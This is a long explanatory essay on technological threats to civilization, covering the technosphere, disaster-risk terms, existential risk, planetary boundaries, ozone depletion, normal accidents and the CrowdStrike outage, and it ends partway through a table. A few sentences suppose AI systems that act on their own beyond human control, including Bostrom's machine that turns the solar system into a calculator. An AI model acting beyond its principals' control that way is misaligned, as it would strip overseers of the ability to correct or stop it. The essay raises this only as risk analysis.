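# Technological Risks to Civilization and the Case for Treating AI as a New Hazard

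## The technosphere, hazards and civilizational risk

Technological risks to civilization are dangers from things people have built that could bring down organised society across much of the world. Nuclear weapons were the first clear case. Researchers have since added engineered viruses, the breakdown of power and financial networks, and artificial intelligence (AI). They disagree about which of these deserves the most worry, and some hold that none is as harmful as the damage technology does to the climate and living nature. Readers need a few terms from geology, disaster management and philosophy to follow the dispute.

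### What the technosphere is

The technosphere is the world's technologies and infrastructure, together with the institutions that run them, seen as one system. The word dates from at least the 1960s, but its current sense comes from papers that Peter Haff published in 2014. Haff is a geologist, civil engineer and physicist, according to Duke University's page *About Peter*. He treated technology as a layer of the planet with energy and matter flowing through it, roughly as a geologist treats the oceans.

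*The technosphere in Earth system analysis* (Donges, Lucht and colleagues, 2017) quotes Haff's inventory of the technosphere. It includes systems for extracting resources and generating power, networks for transport, communication and finance, and cities, factories and farms. It also includes governments, bureaucracies, religious institutions and non-governmental organisations, along with all the parts of these systems, among them "computers, windows, tractors, office memos and humans".

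Haff's definition of the technosphere includes humans and memos because machines depend on them. A power station needs a crew, a fuel contract, regulatory approval and a bank that settles its bills. If any of these is missing for long enough, the turbines stop, even though nothing mechanical has broken. By this definition, then, a failure of the technosphere can start with an administrative problem as easily as with a mechanical one.

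Zalasiewicz, Williams and colleagues suggest in *Scale and diversity of the physical technosphere* that the technosphere is an offshoot of the biosphere, which is all living things and the parts of the Earth they inhabit. The two overlap, since people, cattle and wheat belong to both. But plants live on sunlight, whereas the technosphere gets most of its energy from fossil fuels, as Oregon State University's *Differentiating the Concepts of Biosphere, Technosphere, and Technobiosphere* points out. The biosphere also reuses almost everything it produces, while the technosphere recycles some of its metal, glass and paper and leaves the rest of its waste in landfills, the sea and the atmosphere. Tools change from one human generation to the next, far faster than natural selection alters species.

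Zalasiewicz and colleagues also estimated the mass of the technosphere. They multiplied each component's area by its typical thickness and density. Urban areas, for instance, cover about 3.7 million square kilometres, and the team assumed a layer two metres thick with 1.5 times the density of water, which comes to 11.1 trillion tonnes. Adding rural housing, fields, roads, railways, reservoirs and other components gave a total of about 30 trillion tonnes, or more than 50 kilograms for every square metre of the Earth's surface. All living humans together weigh about a hundred-thousandth of the total.

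The team called these figures "highly preliminary". Over a third of the total is pasture, cropland and trawled sea floor, which people have altered but did not build. Mines, tunnels and boreholes are missing because nobody could quantify them. The estimate also covers only the physical part of the system, so it excludes Haff's bureaucracies. Mass gives an idea of the technosphere's extent but is a poor guide to which parts are dangerous to lose. A payment network on which a continent depends, for example, would add almost nothing to the total.

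The number of people who depend on the technosphere is a better guide to the harm its breakdown could do. Zalasiewicz and colleagues note that it supports roughly a thousand times as many people as lived by hunting and gathering, and about ten times the population of pre-industrial history. If that is right, pre-industrial farming and trade fed about a tenth as many people as are alive now. A lasting breakdown of the technosphere could therefore kill an enormous number of people even if the climate, soils and oceans were undamaged.

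### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

People who manage disasters use "hazard" for the source of a danger and "risk" for the chance and size of the harm. The standard definitions come from a group of government experts, whose recommendations the UN General Assembly endorsed on 2 February 2017 in its resolution *Report of the open-ended intergovernmental expert working group on indicators and terminology* (2017). The group defines a hazard as any process, event or human activity that could kill people or harm their health, damage property, disrupt society and the economy, or degrade the environment.

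This wording includes human activities, which makes it broader than the field's earlier usage, as the UN disaster office and the International Science Council note in their *Update of the UNDRR-ISC Hazard Information Profiles* (2025), a revision of the hazard list based on this definition. The experts named technological hazards as a separate class, which includes industrial pollution, nuclear radiation, factory explosions and dam failures. Their category of human-made hazards excludes armed conflict, which falls under humanitarian law, so the UN counts a leaking reactor as a hazard but not a nuclear war. Writers on civilizational risk nearly always count nuclear war, so the plain definition, without the exclusion, is more useful for their purposes.

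A dam above an empty valley is a hazard because it may crack and burst. The flood could ruin the valley's woods and streams, but it would drown nobody. If 5,000 people then build a town below the dam, the dam is unchanged, but the town adds exposure, the UN's term for the situation of people and property in a place that a hazard can reach. It also adds vulnerability, meaning the conditions that make those people more susceptible to harm, such as light wooden houses on the valley floor, no siren, and a single road out.

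PreventionWeb's *Hazard*, part of an online guide to disaster risk, gives the relation as a product:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

Some invented figures show how it behaves. Let the dam have a 1 in 10,000 chance of bursting in any year, and let a flood kill 40 per cent of the residents. The expected toll is 0.0001 × 5,000 × 0.4, or 0.2 deaths a year. If the town installs a siren and builds a second road, and the share who would die falls to 5 per cent, the toll drops to 0.025, although no engineer has touched the dam. In the empty valley the middle factor is zero, and so is the expected number of deaths. (The UN experts list a fourth factor, capacity, which covers the resources and skills a community has for coping. The shorter formula can absorb it into vulnerability.)

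Multiplying probability by consequence becomes a weaker measure of risk as the possible disaster gets larger. An average of 0.2 deaths a year can mean 2,000 deaths at once, perhaps once in ten thousand years. An insurer that covers many dams can rely on such an average because it spreads the loss across all of them, but there is only one global civilization, so nobody can spread its loss in this way.

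The technosphere also differs from the dam and the town in that it can be both the source of danger and the thing exposed to it. An electricity grid is dangerous when it fails, and hospitals, water pumps and banks rely on it. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024) apply the same three terms, hazard, vulnerability and exposure, to the collapse of civilization and suggest that in systems this complex, vulnerability and exposure may contribute more than the hazard does. This conjecture would be hard to test, but it is a useful corrective to lists of threats that name only the hazards.

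### From local harm to existential risk

A local disaster, such as a burst dam, harms one region or group, and the rest of the world can send help. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm worldwide. A civilizational risk is a risk of harm so wide and deep that organised society could collapse across much of the world. The 1918 influenza pandemic was a global catastrophe that killed tens of millions of people, but governments, harvests and trade carried on. Existential risk is narrower still and covers only human extinction and the permanent loss of humanity's future prospects, so a collapse from which people eventually recovered would not qualify.

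The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known scheme for sorting such cases. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, described a risk by its scope, meaning how many people it threatens, by its intensity, meaning how badly each would suffer, and by its probability. The first two make a grid of six cells. Here it is with a technological example in each:

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
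| Personal | Theft of a car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | The Chernobyl reactor accident | A nuclear strike on a city |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | An engineered virus that kills everyone |

Bostrom himself placed most of these examples. His example of a local, endurable risk was a recession in one country. Chernobyl, which he mentioned elsewhere in the paper among familiar disasters, also fits that cell because the wider region learned to live with the damage. The bottom right cell is existential risk.

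Civilizational risk has no cell of its own in Bostrom's original grid. He defined "endurable" as anything the affected population can recover from or cope with, so even a conventional world war counts as a global, endurable risk. A collapse of civilization followed by a slow recovery would fall in the same cell as the thinning of the ozone layer. Bostrom refined the grid in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He renamed intensity "severity", with the steps imperceptible, endurable and crushing, and extended scope beyond the global to harms that last for many generations and harms that affect nearly all future ones. Only a crushing harm to nearly all future generations is existential, so a collapse that ruins several centuries and then ends can be placed just below that category.

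How much weight to put on the last step depends on values as well as facts. Bostrom quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the 99 per cent war. He saw a far greater difference between the two wars, because survivors of the first might rebuild, and civilization might have almost all of its history still ahead. Someone who agrees with Parfit will care mostly about existential risk, while someone who cares chiefly about people now living will find the 99 per cent war, which counts as a civilizational risk, nearly as bad as the war that kills everyone.

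The United States Code defines existential risk more narrowly than Bostrom does, restricting it to human extinction. It applies "global catastrophic risk" to events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". In a chapter on ecological crisis, Kemp (2023) argues that existing definitions of "existential" do not help assess catastrophic risk, and that it makes little sense to ask whether climate change is an existential threat.

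Probability, the third of Bostrom's dimensions, is the hardest to estimate for new technologies because there are no past cases to count. Bostrom uses the term to mean the best judgement available at the time. Before the first atomic bomb test, some of those involved feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still calls the test the first man-made existential risk because he judges risk by what people had reason to believe when they had to decide.

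### Two routes to harm

Technology can harm civilization indirectly by changing the natural environment. Factories, vehicles and farms release gases and chemicals that alter the climate, water or soil, and these changes harm people. Zalasiewicz and colleagues estimate that human activity has added nearly a trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide to the air, enough to wrap the globe in a layer of the pure gas about a metre thick. AI data centres also contribute to this hazard through the electricity and water they consume.

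Technology can also harm people directly, without first changing the climate or the soil. A weapon can destroy a city, a failing grid can cut off a country's water, an engineered organism can spread through a population, or an AI system can do damage that nobody can stop. Bostrom's 2002 paper gives an example of how little malice this may take. Australian researchers trying to develop a contraceptive virus to control mice altered the mousepox virus and found that their version killed every unvaccinated animal and half of the vaccinated ones. The virus does not affect humans, but Bostrom reports a suspicion that a similar change would make smallpox deadlier. In his hypothetical example for AI, a superintelligent machine told to solve a mathematical problem turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculator.

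Bostrom argues that humanity has survived asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural dangers for hundreds of thousands of years, so these are unlikely to end it in the next hundred. It has no such record with advanced biotechnology or machine intelligence, which is why he is concerned about new technologies. The argument is sound, but it only removes a reason for confidence and doesn't establish how large the new risks are. Bostrom found that estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe this century from all causes were typically 10 to 20 per cent, but he concedes that they rest heavily on subjective judgement.

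A single event can also combine these routes. The blasts in a nuclear war would kill directly, but smoke from burning cities might also block sunlight and chill the planet, a possibility known as nuclear winter. If it did, harvests would fail even in countries that no missile had hit. The UN experts note that a natural event can also set off a technological hazard, as happened in 2011, when a tsunami disabled the cooling systems of the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan.

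Writers disagree about the main source of danger. Some point to environmental damage, and Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) ask in *Climate Endgame* whether climate change alone could cause worldwide collapse or even extinction. Others point to the technosphere as a whole, which Haff thinks is largely outside human control. Those who regard AI as a new kind of hazard worry about systems that could act on their own and that people might be unable to bring back under control. Their critics regard AI as a powerful but normal technology, whose dangers societies can manage much as they managed those of earlier inventions.

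## The view that environmental damage is the greater threat

Many Earth-system scientists, who study the air, oceans, ice, soils and living things as one connected system, think technology's worst danger is the damage it does to that system. Johan Rockström, one of the most prominent, directs the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) in Germany. His case begins with the Holocene, the epoch since the last ice age. In *Diagnosing earth's tipping points*, Rockström (2025) points out that the planet's average temperature has stayed within about half a degree of 14°C for the 12,000 years in which people took up farming and built cities. Before that, humans numbered at most a few million hunters and gatherers, who lived through two ice ages and wide swings in climate. In his account, farming became worthwhile because the rains and the warm months began to arrive at roughly the same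 time every year.

Rockström writes that the world is on course to warm by at least 2.7°C above pre-industrial levels by 2100, and the planet has not been that warm for three million years. Civilization would not necessarily collapse, because irrigation, grain stores and world trade let modern societies get through weather that would have ruined early farmers. But Rockström sees no evidence that anyone could feed eight billion people on a planet that warm.

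### How scientists set a planetary boundary

A planetary boundary is a proposed limit on a measured feature of the Earth system, beyond which the risk of large or irreversible change rises. *A Safe Operating Space for Humanity* (Rockström, Steffen and colleagues, 2009) proposed nine boundaries, covering climate, biodiversity, the nitrogen and phosphorus cycles, the ozone layer, ocean acidity, fresh water, land use, chemical pollution and fine particles in the air.

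To set a boundary, the team picks a control variable, a measurable quantity that tracks the process. It then estimates the range of values in which a dangerous threshold probably lies and places the boundary at the cautious end of that range.

For climate, the main control variable is the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air. Records of ancient climates suggest that the planet was largely free of ice until carbon dioxide fell below about 450 parts per million (ppm), give or take 100. A lasting concentration somewhere between 350 and 550 ppm might therefore melt the great polar ice sheets. The team set the boundary at 350 ppm, the bottom of that range. The air held about 280 ppm before industrialisation and 387 ppm when they wrote.

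The average carbon dioxide concentration for 2025 was 426.8 ppm, according to *Greenhouse gas levels once again reach record high* (2026), a release from the WMO, the UN's weather agency. *Planetary Health Check 2025* (Sakschewski, Caesar et al., 2025), PIK's yearly assessment of the boundaries, also puts a "high-risk line" at 450 ppm. The 2025 average is about three-quarters of the way from the boundary to that line. Global Issues' *Record carbon dioxide levels will impact us for centuries* (2026) gives an average rise of 2.4 ppm a year for 2011 to 2020, three times the rate of the 1960s, and 2.8 ppm for the latest year. At either rate, the concentration will reach 450 ppm between 2033 and 2035.

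The climate boundary has a second control variable, radiative forcing, which is the rate at which human activity adds energy to each square metre of the planet. It includes the effects of methane and other gases as well as carbon dioxide. Sakschewski and colleagues put it at 2.97 watts per square metre, against a boundary of 1 and a high-risk line of 1.5, so by this measure the climate is already well inside the high-risk zone.

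Carbon dioxide passed the 350 ppm boundary in 1987, and no disaster followed that year. Thompson (2026) reports in *9 ‘boundaries’ keep Earth livable. We’ve breached 7 of them* that Katherine Richardson, an Earth-system scientist at the University of Copenhagen, compares a crossed boundary to high blood pressure, which makes a heart attack more likely but not certain. The choice of 350 also reflects an attitude to risk. Rockström and colleagues said that deciding on a safe distance "involves normative judgements", and a society more willing to accept risk could have chosen 450 from the same evidence.

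Other boundaries rest on weaker evidence. The biodiversity limit is ten extinctions per million species a year, at least ten times the natural rate. The team called this limit "only a very preliminary estimate" and described the nitrogen limit as a first guess. *Planetary Boundaries* (2009), the group's longer paper from the same year, describes all its figures as "rough, first estimates only".

### How many boundaries humanity has crossed

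In 2009 the team judged that humanity had crossed three of the nine boundaries: climate change, biodiversity loss and the nitrogen cycle. *Earth beyond six of nine planetary boundaries* (Richardson, Steffen and colleagues, 2023) counted six. The 2025 Health Check added ocean acidification as the seventh, and the newest edition, PIK's *Planetary Health Check* (2026), again counts seven. Thompson reports that all seven are at their worst values since scientists devised the scheme. *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (Sangomla, 2026) reports that four of them are in the high-risk zone: climate change, biosphere integrity, nutrient flows and synthetic substances.

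The rise from three crossed boundaries to seven exaggerates the speed of the decline, because scientists changed their measures over the same period. The 2009 team quantified only seven of the nine boundaries, and scientists did not quantify all nine until 2023. The original measure for fresh water was the volume people consume, which was well within its limit. The current measures are the shares of land where people have disturbed river flow or soil moisture, and both exceed their limits.

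The limit for ocean acidification has been revised since 2009. It is based on the saturation of aragonite, a mineral that corals and many shellfish build with. Saturation falls as the water becomes more acidic. In 2009 the limit was 2.75 and the measured value was 2.90. In the 2025 Health Check the limit is 2.86 and the measured value is 2.84, so the ocean would still be within the original limit. The trend is real, though, because regardless of where the limit is set, the measured value has fallen and the air holds 40 ppm more carbon dioxide than it did in 2009.

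### From gradual damage to collapse

None of the nine boundaries marks a point at which civilization fails. The argument that environmental damage could become a civilizational risk needs further steps, and the first is usually a tipping point, a threshold in a large part of the Earth system beyond which change reinforces itself. Melting sea ice, for example, uncovers dark water, which absorbs more sunlight than ice does and so melts more ice. The Amazon forest recycles much of its own rain, so clearing part of it dries out the rest and kills more trees. Sakschewski and colleagues compare a tipping point to a cliff at the end of a foggy road, because nobody knows exactly where the edge is. In this comparison, the planetary boundaries are stop signs placed well short of the cliff.

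Rockström lists 16 parts of the Earth system that could pass a tipping point, among them the Greenland ice sheet, the Amazon and the Atlantic current that carries warm water north. The risk of this rises steeply between 1 and 2°C of warming, according to the 2025 Health Check. Thompson reports that the United Nations acknowledged in September 2026 that the world will exceed 1.5°C. The south-eastern Amazon already gives off more carbon than it takes in.

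Some of these changes would come slowly. A large ice sheet takes centuries or longer to melt, which gives coastal cities time to build defences or move. Rockström says that stabilising processes still dominate. Oceans and land ecosystems absorb about half of the carbon dioxide people emit, and the oceans have taken up about 90 per cent of the extra heat. But he worries that this buffer is wearing out. Even if the world reached net zero carbon dioxide emissions by 2050, he argues, the planet would still drift towards instability unless people also protected the forests, soils and seas that absorb carbon.

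Climate change can harm people sooner through the food supply. A bad harvest in one country does little harm to the world if other exporters have grain to sell. Tigchelaar, Battisti and colleagues (2018), in *Future Warming Increases Probability of Globally Synchronized Maize Production Shocks*, estimated how likely the four largest maize exporters are to have bad harvests together. These countries supply 87 per cent of the maize traded between countries. The chance that all four lose more than a tenth of their crop in the same year is close to zero today, but rises to 7 per cent a year with 2°C of warming and 86 per cent with 4°C. The calculation assumes that breeders do not develop more heat-tolerant maize, so the 86 per cent figure may overstate the risk.

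Governments can make a food shortage worse by banning exports. When drought and heat ruined much of Russia's wheat in 2010, the government banned exports and the world price jumped. If several exporters did this in the same year, poor importing countries might be unable to afford enough food. Hunger could then bring down governments or start wars, and a war between nuclear powers would be a civilizational risk by itself.

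The evidence is weakest on conflict. Mach, Kraan and colleagues (2019), in *Climate as a Risk Factor for Armed Conflict*, questioned a group of experts who had often disagreed in print. The experts' best estimates were that climate had influenced 3 to 20 per cent of the risk of armed conflict within countries over the past century. They thought poverty, weak states and inequality mattered more, though they expected the influence of climate to grow. No past case shows warming leading to worldwide collapse.

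### *Climate Endgame* and its critics

In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu, Rockström and eight colleagues argued that scientists know too little about such chains because they rarely study them. They cited an analysis that found too little coverage of warming of 3°C or more, given its likelihood, in reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research. They suggested that scientists may lean towards cautious conclusions, and that governments had focused research on their targets of 1.5 and 2°C.

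The paper proposes a research programme and does not estimate the probability of collapse. It calls for studies of how warming could kill on a vast scale through famine, extreme weather, war and disease, and of how a shock in one system, such as food, could spread to finance or politics. One of its examples is the number of people living in places where the temperature averages more than 29°C over the year, which could rise from about 30 million today to two billion by 2070 if emissions and population both keep growing strongly.

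Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022) replied in *Catastrophic Climate Risks Should Be Neither Understated nor Overstated* that climate researchers had, if anything, paid too much attention to extreme futures. Thousands of studies use high-emission scenarios, some of which assume a huge expansion of coal use that now looks implausible. A reader of those studies could easily mistake the worst case for the expected one.

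Kemp and colleagues answered that the catastrophic risks were still neglected and plausible. The two sides are partly addressing different questions. Burgess and colleagues are right about emissions, which weakens projections such as the two billion people in extreme heat. But warming also depends on how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, which scientists have not determined precisely. If the response is strong, middling emissions could still bring more than 3°C of warming. A study of average crop yields under a high-emission scenario is also little guide to what happens when harvests fail in several exporting countries in one year. The reply by Burgess and colleagues therefore weakens some of the numbers more than it weakens the complaint that chains of events have been neglected.

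### CFCs and the ozone layer

Earth-system scientists can also point to a product that seemed harmless but turned out to threaten the whole planet. In the 1920s refrigerators used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison a household if they leaked. In 1928 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, and his colleagues found a replacement among the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon. CFCs do not burn, are barely toxic and react with almost nothing. Manufacturers put them in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam.

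Because CFCs react with almost nothing, they also stay in the air for decades. The British scientist James Lovelock built a detector sensitive enough to find them, took it on a voyage towards Antarctica in 1971 and detected a CFC all along the route. He reported that it posed no conceivable hazard. At the University of California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland asked where the gases would end up, and published their answer in 1974. CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, more than ten kilometres above the ground, where ultraviolet light splits them and frees chlorine atoms. The chlorine then attacks ozone, the form of oxygen that shields the surface from most of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet light:

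Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can start again. One atom can destroy about 100,000 molecules of ozone before it ends up in a less reactive compound.

Manufacturers dismissed this as an unproven theory. DuPont, the largest of them, campaigned against regulation but promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs were harming people's health by damaging the ozone layer. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but other uses kept growing.

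In 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported that October ozone levels above Halley Bay, a British research station in Antarctica, had fallen from about 300 Dobson units to about 200 in under three decades. (At ground-level pressure, 300 units of ozone would make a layer three millimetres thick.) A NASA satellite had recorded the same low values, but its software had flagged them as probable errors. Molina and Rowland had predicted a slow thinning around the world, but not this "ozone hole", because their calculation left out reactions on the icy clouds that form over the pole in winter.

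Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, while the cause of the ozone hole was still in dispute, and agreed to cut CFC production by about half before the end of the century. That same month, research aircraft flew through the hole and found the least ozone where there was the most chlorine monoxide (ClO). DuPont announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. Later amendments replaced the cut with a complete ban, which took effect in 1996 for rich countries and 2010 for the rest, and set up a fund to help poorer countries switch. Every member state of the United Nations has joined the protocol. In 2018 monitoring stations detected new emissions of one banned CFC, which researchers traced largely to eastern China, and the emissions fell again within a few years.

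The ozone layer is recovering. The 2025 Health Check puts the global average at 285.7 Dobson units, above the safe minimum of 277 and close to the pre-industrial value of 290 used in the 2009 planetary boundaries study. In 2022, an international scientific panel projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica. Ozone and fine particles are the only two boundaries to have improved over the past decade, according to We Don't Have Time's *Seven of the nine planetary boundaries are broken* (2026). A 2009 simulation by Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA found that, without the Montreal Protocol, two-thirds of the world's ozone would have been destroyed by 2065.

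Globaïa's *Planetary Health Check 2026* (2026), a companion to PIK's report, offers the ozone layer's recovery as proof that people can defend planetary limits when they act together. That is fair, but CFCs were an easier problem than carbon dioxide. A few dozen companies made them and soon had substitutes to sell, whereas coal, oil and gas still supply most of the world's energy. Some of the substitutes were also powerful greenhouse gases, so governments agreed in 2016 to reduce those as well.

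### Measured harm and projected harm

People who put the environment first do not usually deny that AI carries risks. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) lists AI in military decision-making beside climate change and ecological collapse. Galaz, Schewenius and colleagues (2025), in *AI for a Planet Under Pressure*, treat AI mainly as a research tool, useful for tasks such as detecting tipping points, and the risks they stress are its environmental footprint, its biases and unequal access to it. (Google DeepMind, an AI developer, paid for the project's workshop and employs two of the authors.)

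People who hold this view give the environment priority because the evidence of harm is stronger. Monitoring stations record the rise in carbon dioxide every year, and physicists have a well-tested account of how it warms the planet. People are already dying in heatwaves that climate change made worse. The civilizational harms feared from AI, by contrast, are largely projections about systems that do not yet exist or have not yet failed in that way. If money and political attention are limited, proponents argue, both should go first to the damage that is under way.

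Opinion surveys lend this view some support. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), respondents from business, government and academia ranked extreme weather, biodiversity loss and critical change to Earth systems as the three most severe risks of the next ten years. They ranked harm from AI fifth over that period but thirtieth over the next two years, so they expect it to grow quickly. However, such surveys measure how worried people are, not how dangerous the risks are.

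The main reply is that measurements show which harm has already happened, and a larger one may still be coming. Even within climate science, the warming has been measured, but the simultaneous crop failures and the collapse that would make it a civilizational risk are projections, as an AI disaster is. The history of ozone depletion also gives a reason to act before harm is measured. In 1974 Molina and Rowland calculated that ozone would be lost, but no one had yet measured a loss. By the time researchers reported the ozone hole eleven years later, factories had released millions more tonnes of gases that last for decades, and the ozone layer over Antarctica will be recovering from them until the 2060s.

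## The view that the danger lies in the technological system as a whole

The ban on CFCs removed one dangerous family of products, but some researchers think a larger danger lies in the technosphere itself rather than in any single technology. The technosphere is a network that billions of people depend on and nobody designed as a whole. Its parts can fail in unforeseen combinations, and it may be developing in a direction that nobody chose.

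### Haff's rules

Peter Haff, who gave the technosphere its current meaning, holds the strongest version of this view. His *Humans and technology in the Anthropocene* (2014) sets out six rules for how people and large technological systems affect each other. Under the rule of inaccessibility, the large parts of the technosphere cannot act directly on individual people. A national tax system, for instance, reaches a taxpayer only through something of human size, such as a letter or an official. Under the rule of impotence, most people cannot significantly change how a large system behaves. For example, a commuter who gives up driving has no measurable effect on the oil industry.

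The rule of impotence has exceptions. Mendes (2021), in *Does the Sustainability of the Anthropocene Technosphere Imply an Existential Risk*, points out that a few saboteurs can black out much of a country by damaging its power grid. A small group may therefore be able to break a large system even if it could never redirect it.

Haff's rule of control is that nobody can control a technological system with a wider range of behaviour than their own. The idea goes back to Ross Ashby, a British pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. If a machine can go wrong in ten ways, each needing its own remedy, an operator with four remedies will leave at least six faults uncorrected. A captain can command a warship because its designers kept its behaviour within what a captain and crew can handle. The technosphere "is not a giant version of a navy ship",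 in Haff's words, quoted by Mendes, and nobody has limited its behaviour in this way.

Under two more of Haff's rules, most people must do some work that keeps the technosphere running, and the technosphere must provide most people with conditions in which they can live and work. The second rule is mildly reassuring, since a system that starved its workers would soon stop. But it only describes a condition for the technosphere to last, which the technosphere could stop meeting.

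Haff (2023), in *Technosphere*, explains how the technosphere might break down. He says its purpose is its own survival, though he does not think it is conscious or intends anything. In his view, people need ever more energy to improve their lives and to prepare for pandemics, asteroid strikes and other disasters, but growing energy use also has side effects, including new pathogens, cyber weapons and climate change. If these arrive faster than people can adapt, people will no longer be able to do the work on which the technosphere depends, and it will break down. Haff does not estimate how quickly the side effects would have to arrive for this to happen.

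### Whether societies can still steer

Donges and colleagues agree that existing technology limits what people can do. The move to renewable power is slow because investors in coal plants and pipelines want their money back and much of the public wants the energy. But Donges and colleagues see "at best mixed evidence" that technology develops independently of what people intend. Besides CFCs, they point to Germany's withdrawal from nuclear power, which was still under way when they wrote. The German government chose a rapid exit after the 2011 Fukushima accident, and operators shut down the last three reactors in April 2023.

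Donges and colleagues mainly object that Haff moves too quickly from individuals to societies. One person cannot redirect an energy system, but a parliament or a large social movement sometimes can. They call this collective power "macro-agency". Ashby's reasoning allows for it, because a regulator with hundreds of specialists has far more possible responses than any one person. People also act on theories about their own societies, so a widely believed theory that nobody can control technology might discourage them from trying.

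The two examples are less helpful for judging the system as a whole. Refrigerators kept working with other gases, and Germans kept using electricity from other sources. In both cases a society replaced one component and kept what it had provided. Haff replied to Donges and colleagues that physical necessity limits which goals people can achieve, however humane. That may be true, but it does not explain why the CFC ban succeeded. On this evidence, institutions can remove a technology when they have a substitute, but their ability to change the direction of the whole technosphere remains unproven.

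### Normal accidents

Haff is concerned with where the technosphere is heading over decades. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow set out a theory of how technological systems break down within minutes. He began with Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania where part of a reactor core melted in March 1979.

The accident began when the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but maintenance workers had left the pumps' valves closed, so no water got through. Pressure in the reactor rose and a relief valve opened, as it should have, but then it stuck open and cooling water escaped. A light in the control room went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but the light showed only whether the valve had received a signal to close. The operators also concluded from another instrument that the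 reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. The plant could probably have coped with any one of these small faults.

Perrow called this a normal accident because he thought that some systems will have such accidents sooner or later, however careful their staff are. These systems combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see at the time. A tightly coupled system has little slack, so one failure causes the next before anyone can step in. A nuclear plant has both properties. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a cancelled lecture can wait a week, and a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple.

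The operators of such a plant face conflicting demands. They need the freedom to improvise when a fault is puzzling, but they need to follow a drill exactly and at once to stop a fast-moving one. Extra safety devices can make matters worse because each adds parts that may interact with the rest.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, disagreed that such accidents are inevitable. They studied air traffic control and US Navy aircraft carriers, which are complex and tightly coupled but have few serious accidents. They attributed this record to constant training, overlapping checks and a culture in which even junior sailors can halt flight operations if they see something wrong. Their work is good evidence that a single organisation can do much better than Perrow expected, but it is less encouraging about the technosphere, where millions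 of separate owners run connected systems with no common command or training.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 a faulty software update from the American company CrowdStrike caused one of the largest computer failures on record. The update was for Falcon, which monitors computers for signs of attack. Falcon runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer instead of a single program.

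At 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike sent Windows computers a small file of instructions for recognising a type of attack. The file used 21 items of data, but the Falcon program supplied only 20. When Falcon looked for the missing item, it read memory it should not have accessed, and Windows crashed. Many machines restarted, loaded the same file and crashed again.

The mismatch had been in the software since February, but nobody had noticed because earlier files didn't use the 21st item. CrowdStrike's automatic checker passed the new file because it was designed on the assumption that Falcon would supply all 21 items. As at Three Mile Island, several small oversights had combined. The system was also tightly coupled, because CrowdStrike sent the file to all the affected customers at once instead of trying it on a small group first.

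CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had crashed by then, less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers. But CrowdStrike's customers included many large organisations that other people rely on. Airlines cancelled more than 5,000 flights that day, hospitals postponed appointments and operations, and some American emergency call centres lost service. Parametrix, a company that insures against computer outages, estimated direct losses of 5.4 billion dollars for the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, excluding Microsoft. Delta Air Lines put its own cost at about 500 million dollars. The outage also led the UK government to add an entry to its register of national risks.

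The damage could be repaired because the crash destroyed no hardware or stored data. CrowdStrike identified the cause within hours, and technicians could start a machine in a restricted mode and delete the faulty file. They often had to do this by hand on each machine, but CrowdStrike reported that 97 per cent of its Windows sensors were running again by 25 July. Macs, Linux computers and more than 99 per cent of Windows machines kept working throughout. Electricity and telephone networks also stayed up, so technicians could look up the instructions and travel to the machines. A failure that also took down those networks would have been much harder to reverse.

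The outage supports Perrow's account of how faults spread more than his belief that such accidents are inevitable. CrowdStrike has since begun to release these files in stages and to give customers more control over when they receive them. Either measure would probably have kept the outage small, and neither costs much.

### Fourteen traps

A society can also get into trouble gradually, by adopting things that serve it well at first and become hard to give up. In *Evolution of the polycrisis*, Søgaard Jørgensen, Jansen and colleagues (2023) compare this to what biologists call an evolutionary trap. Seabirds that eat floating plastic are in such a trap, because they follow cues that used to lead them to food. The team looked for similar traps in the Anthropocene, the proposed name for the period in which human activity dominates planetary change.

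The work took place at the Stockholm Resilience Centre between 2020 and 2022. The researchers first asked the centre's staff which processes shape the Anthropocene, and 28 people named 61. After four seminars on evolution, ten of the paper's authors proposed traps in writing, and the researchers narrowed the proposals to 14 in two half-day workshops. To qualify, a trap had to begin as something useful, harm human well-being worldwide or be plausibly expected to, and have a mechanism that makes escape harder.

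Three of the authors then judged how far each trap had progressed, with help from the others. They used four phases, which they illustrated with antibiotics. Doctors begin to use the drugs (phase 1), and health care comes to depend on them (phase 2). Poor monitoring hides the spread of resistant bacteria (phase 3), until some infections resist every drug and hospitals have nothing to replace them with (phase 4). Five of the traps concern technology:

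| Technology trap | What can go wrong | Phase | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure lock-in | Societies keep harmful systems, such as coal plants, because they have already paid for them | 3–4 | Mixed |
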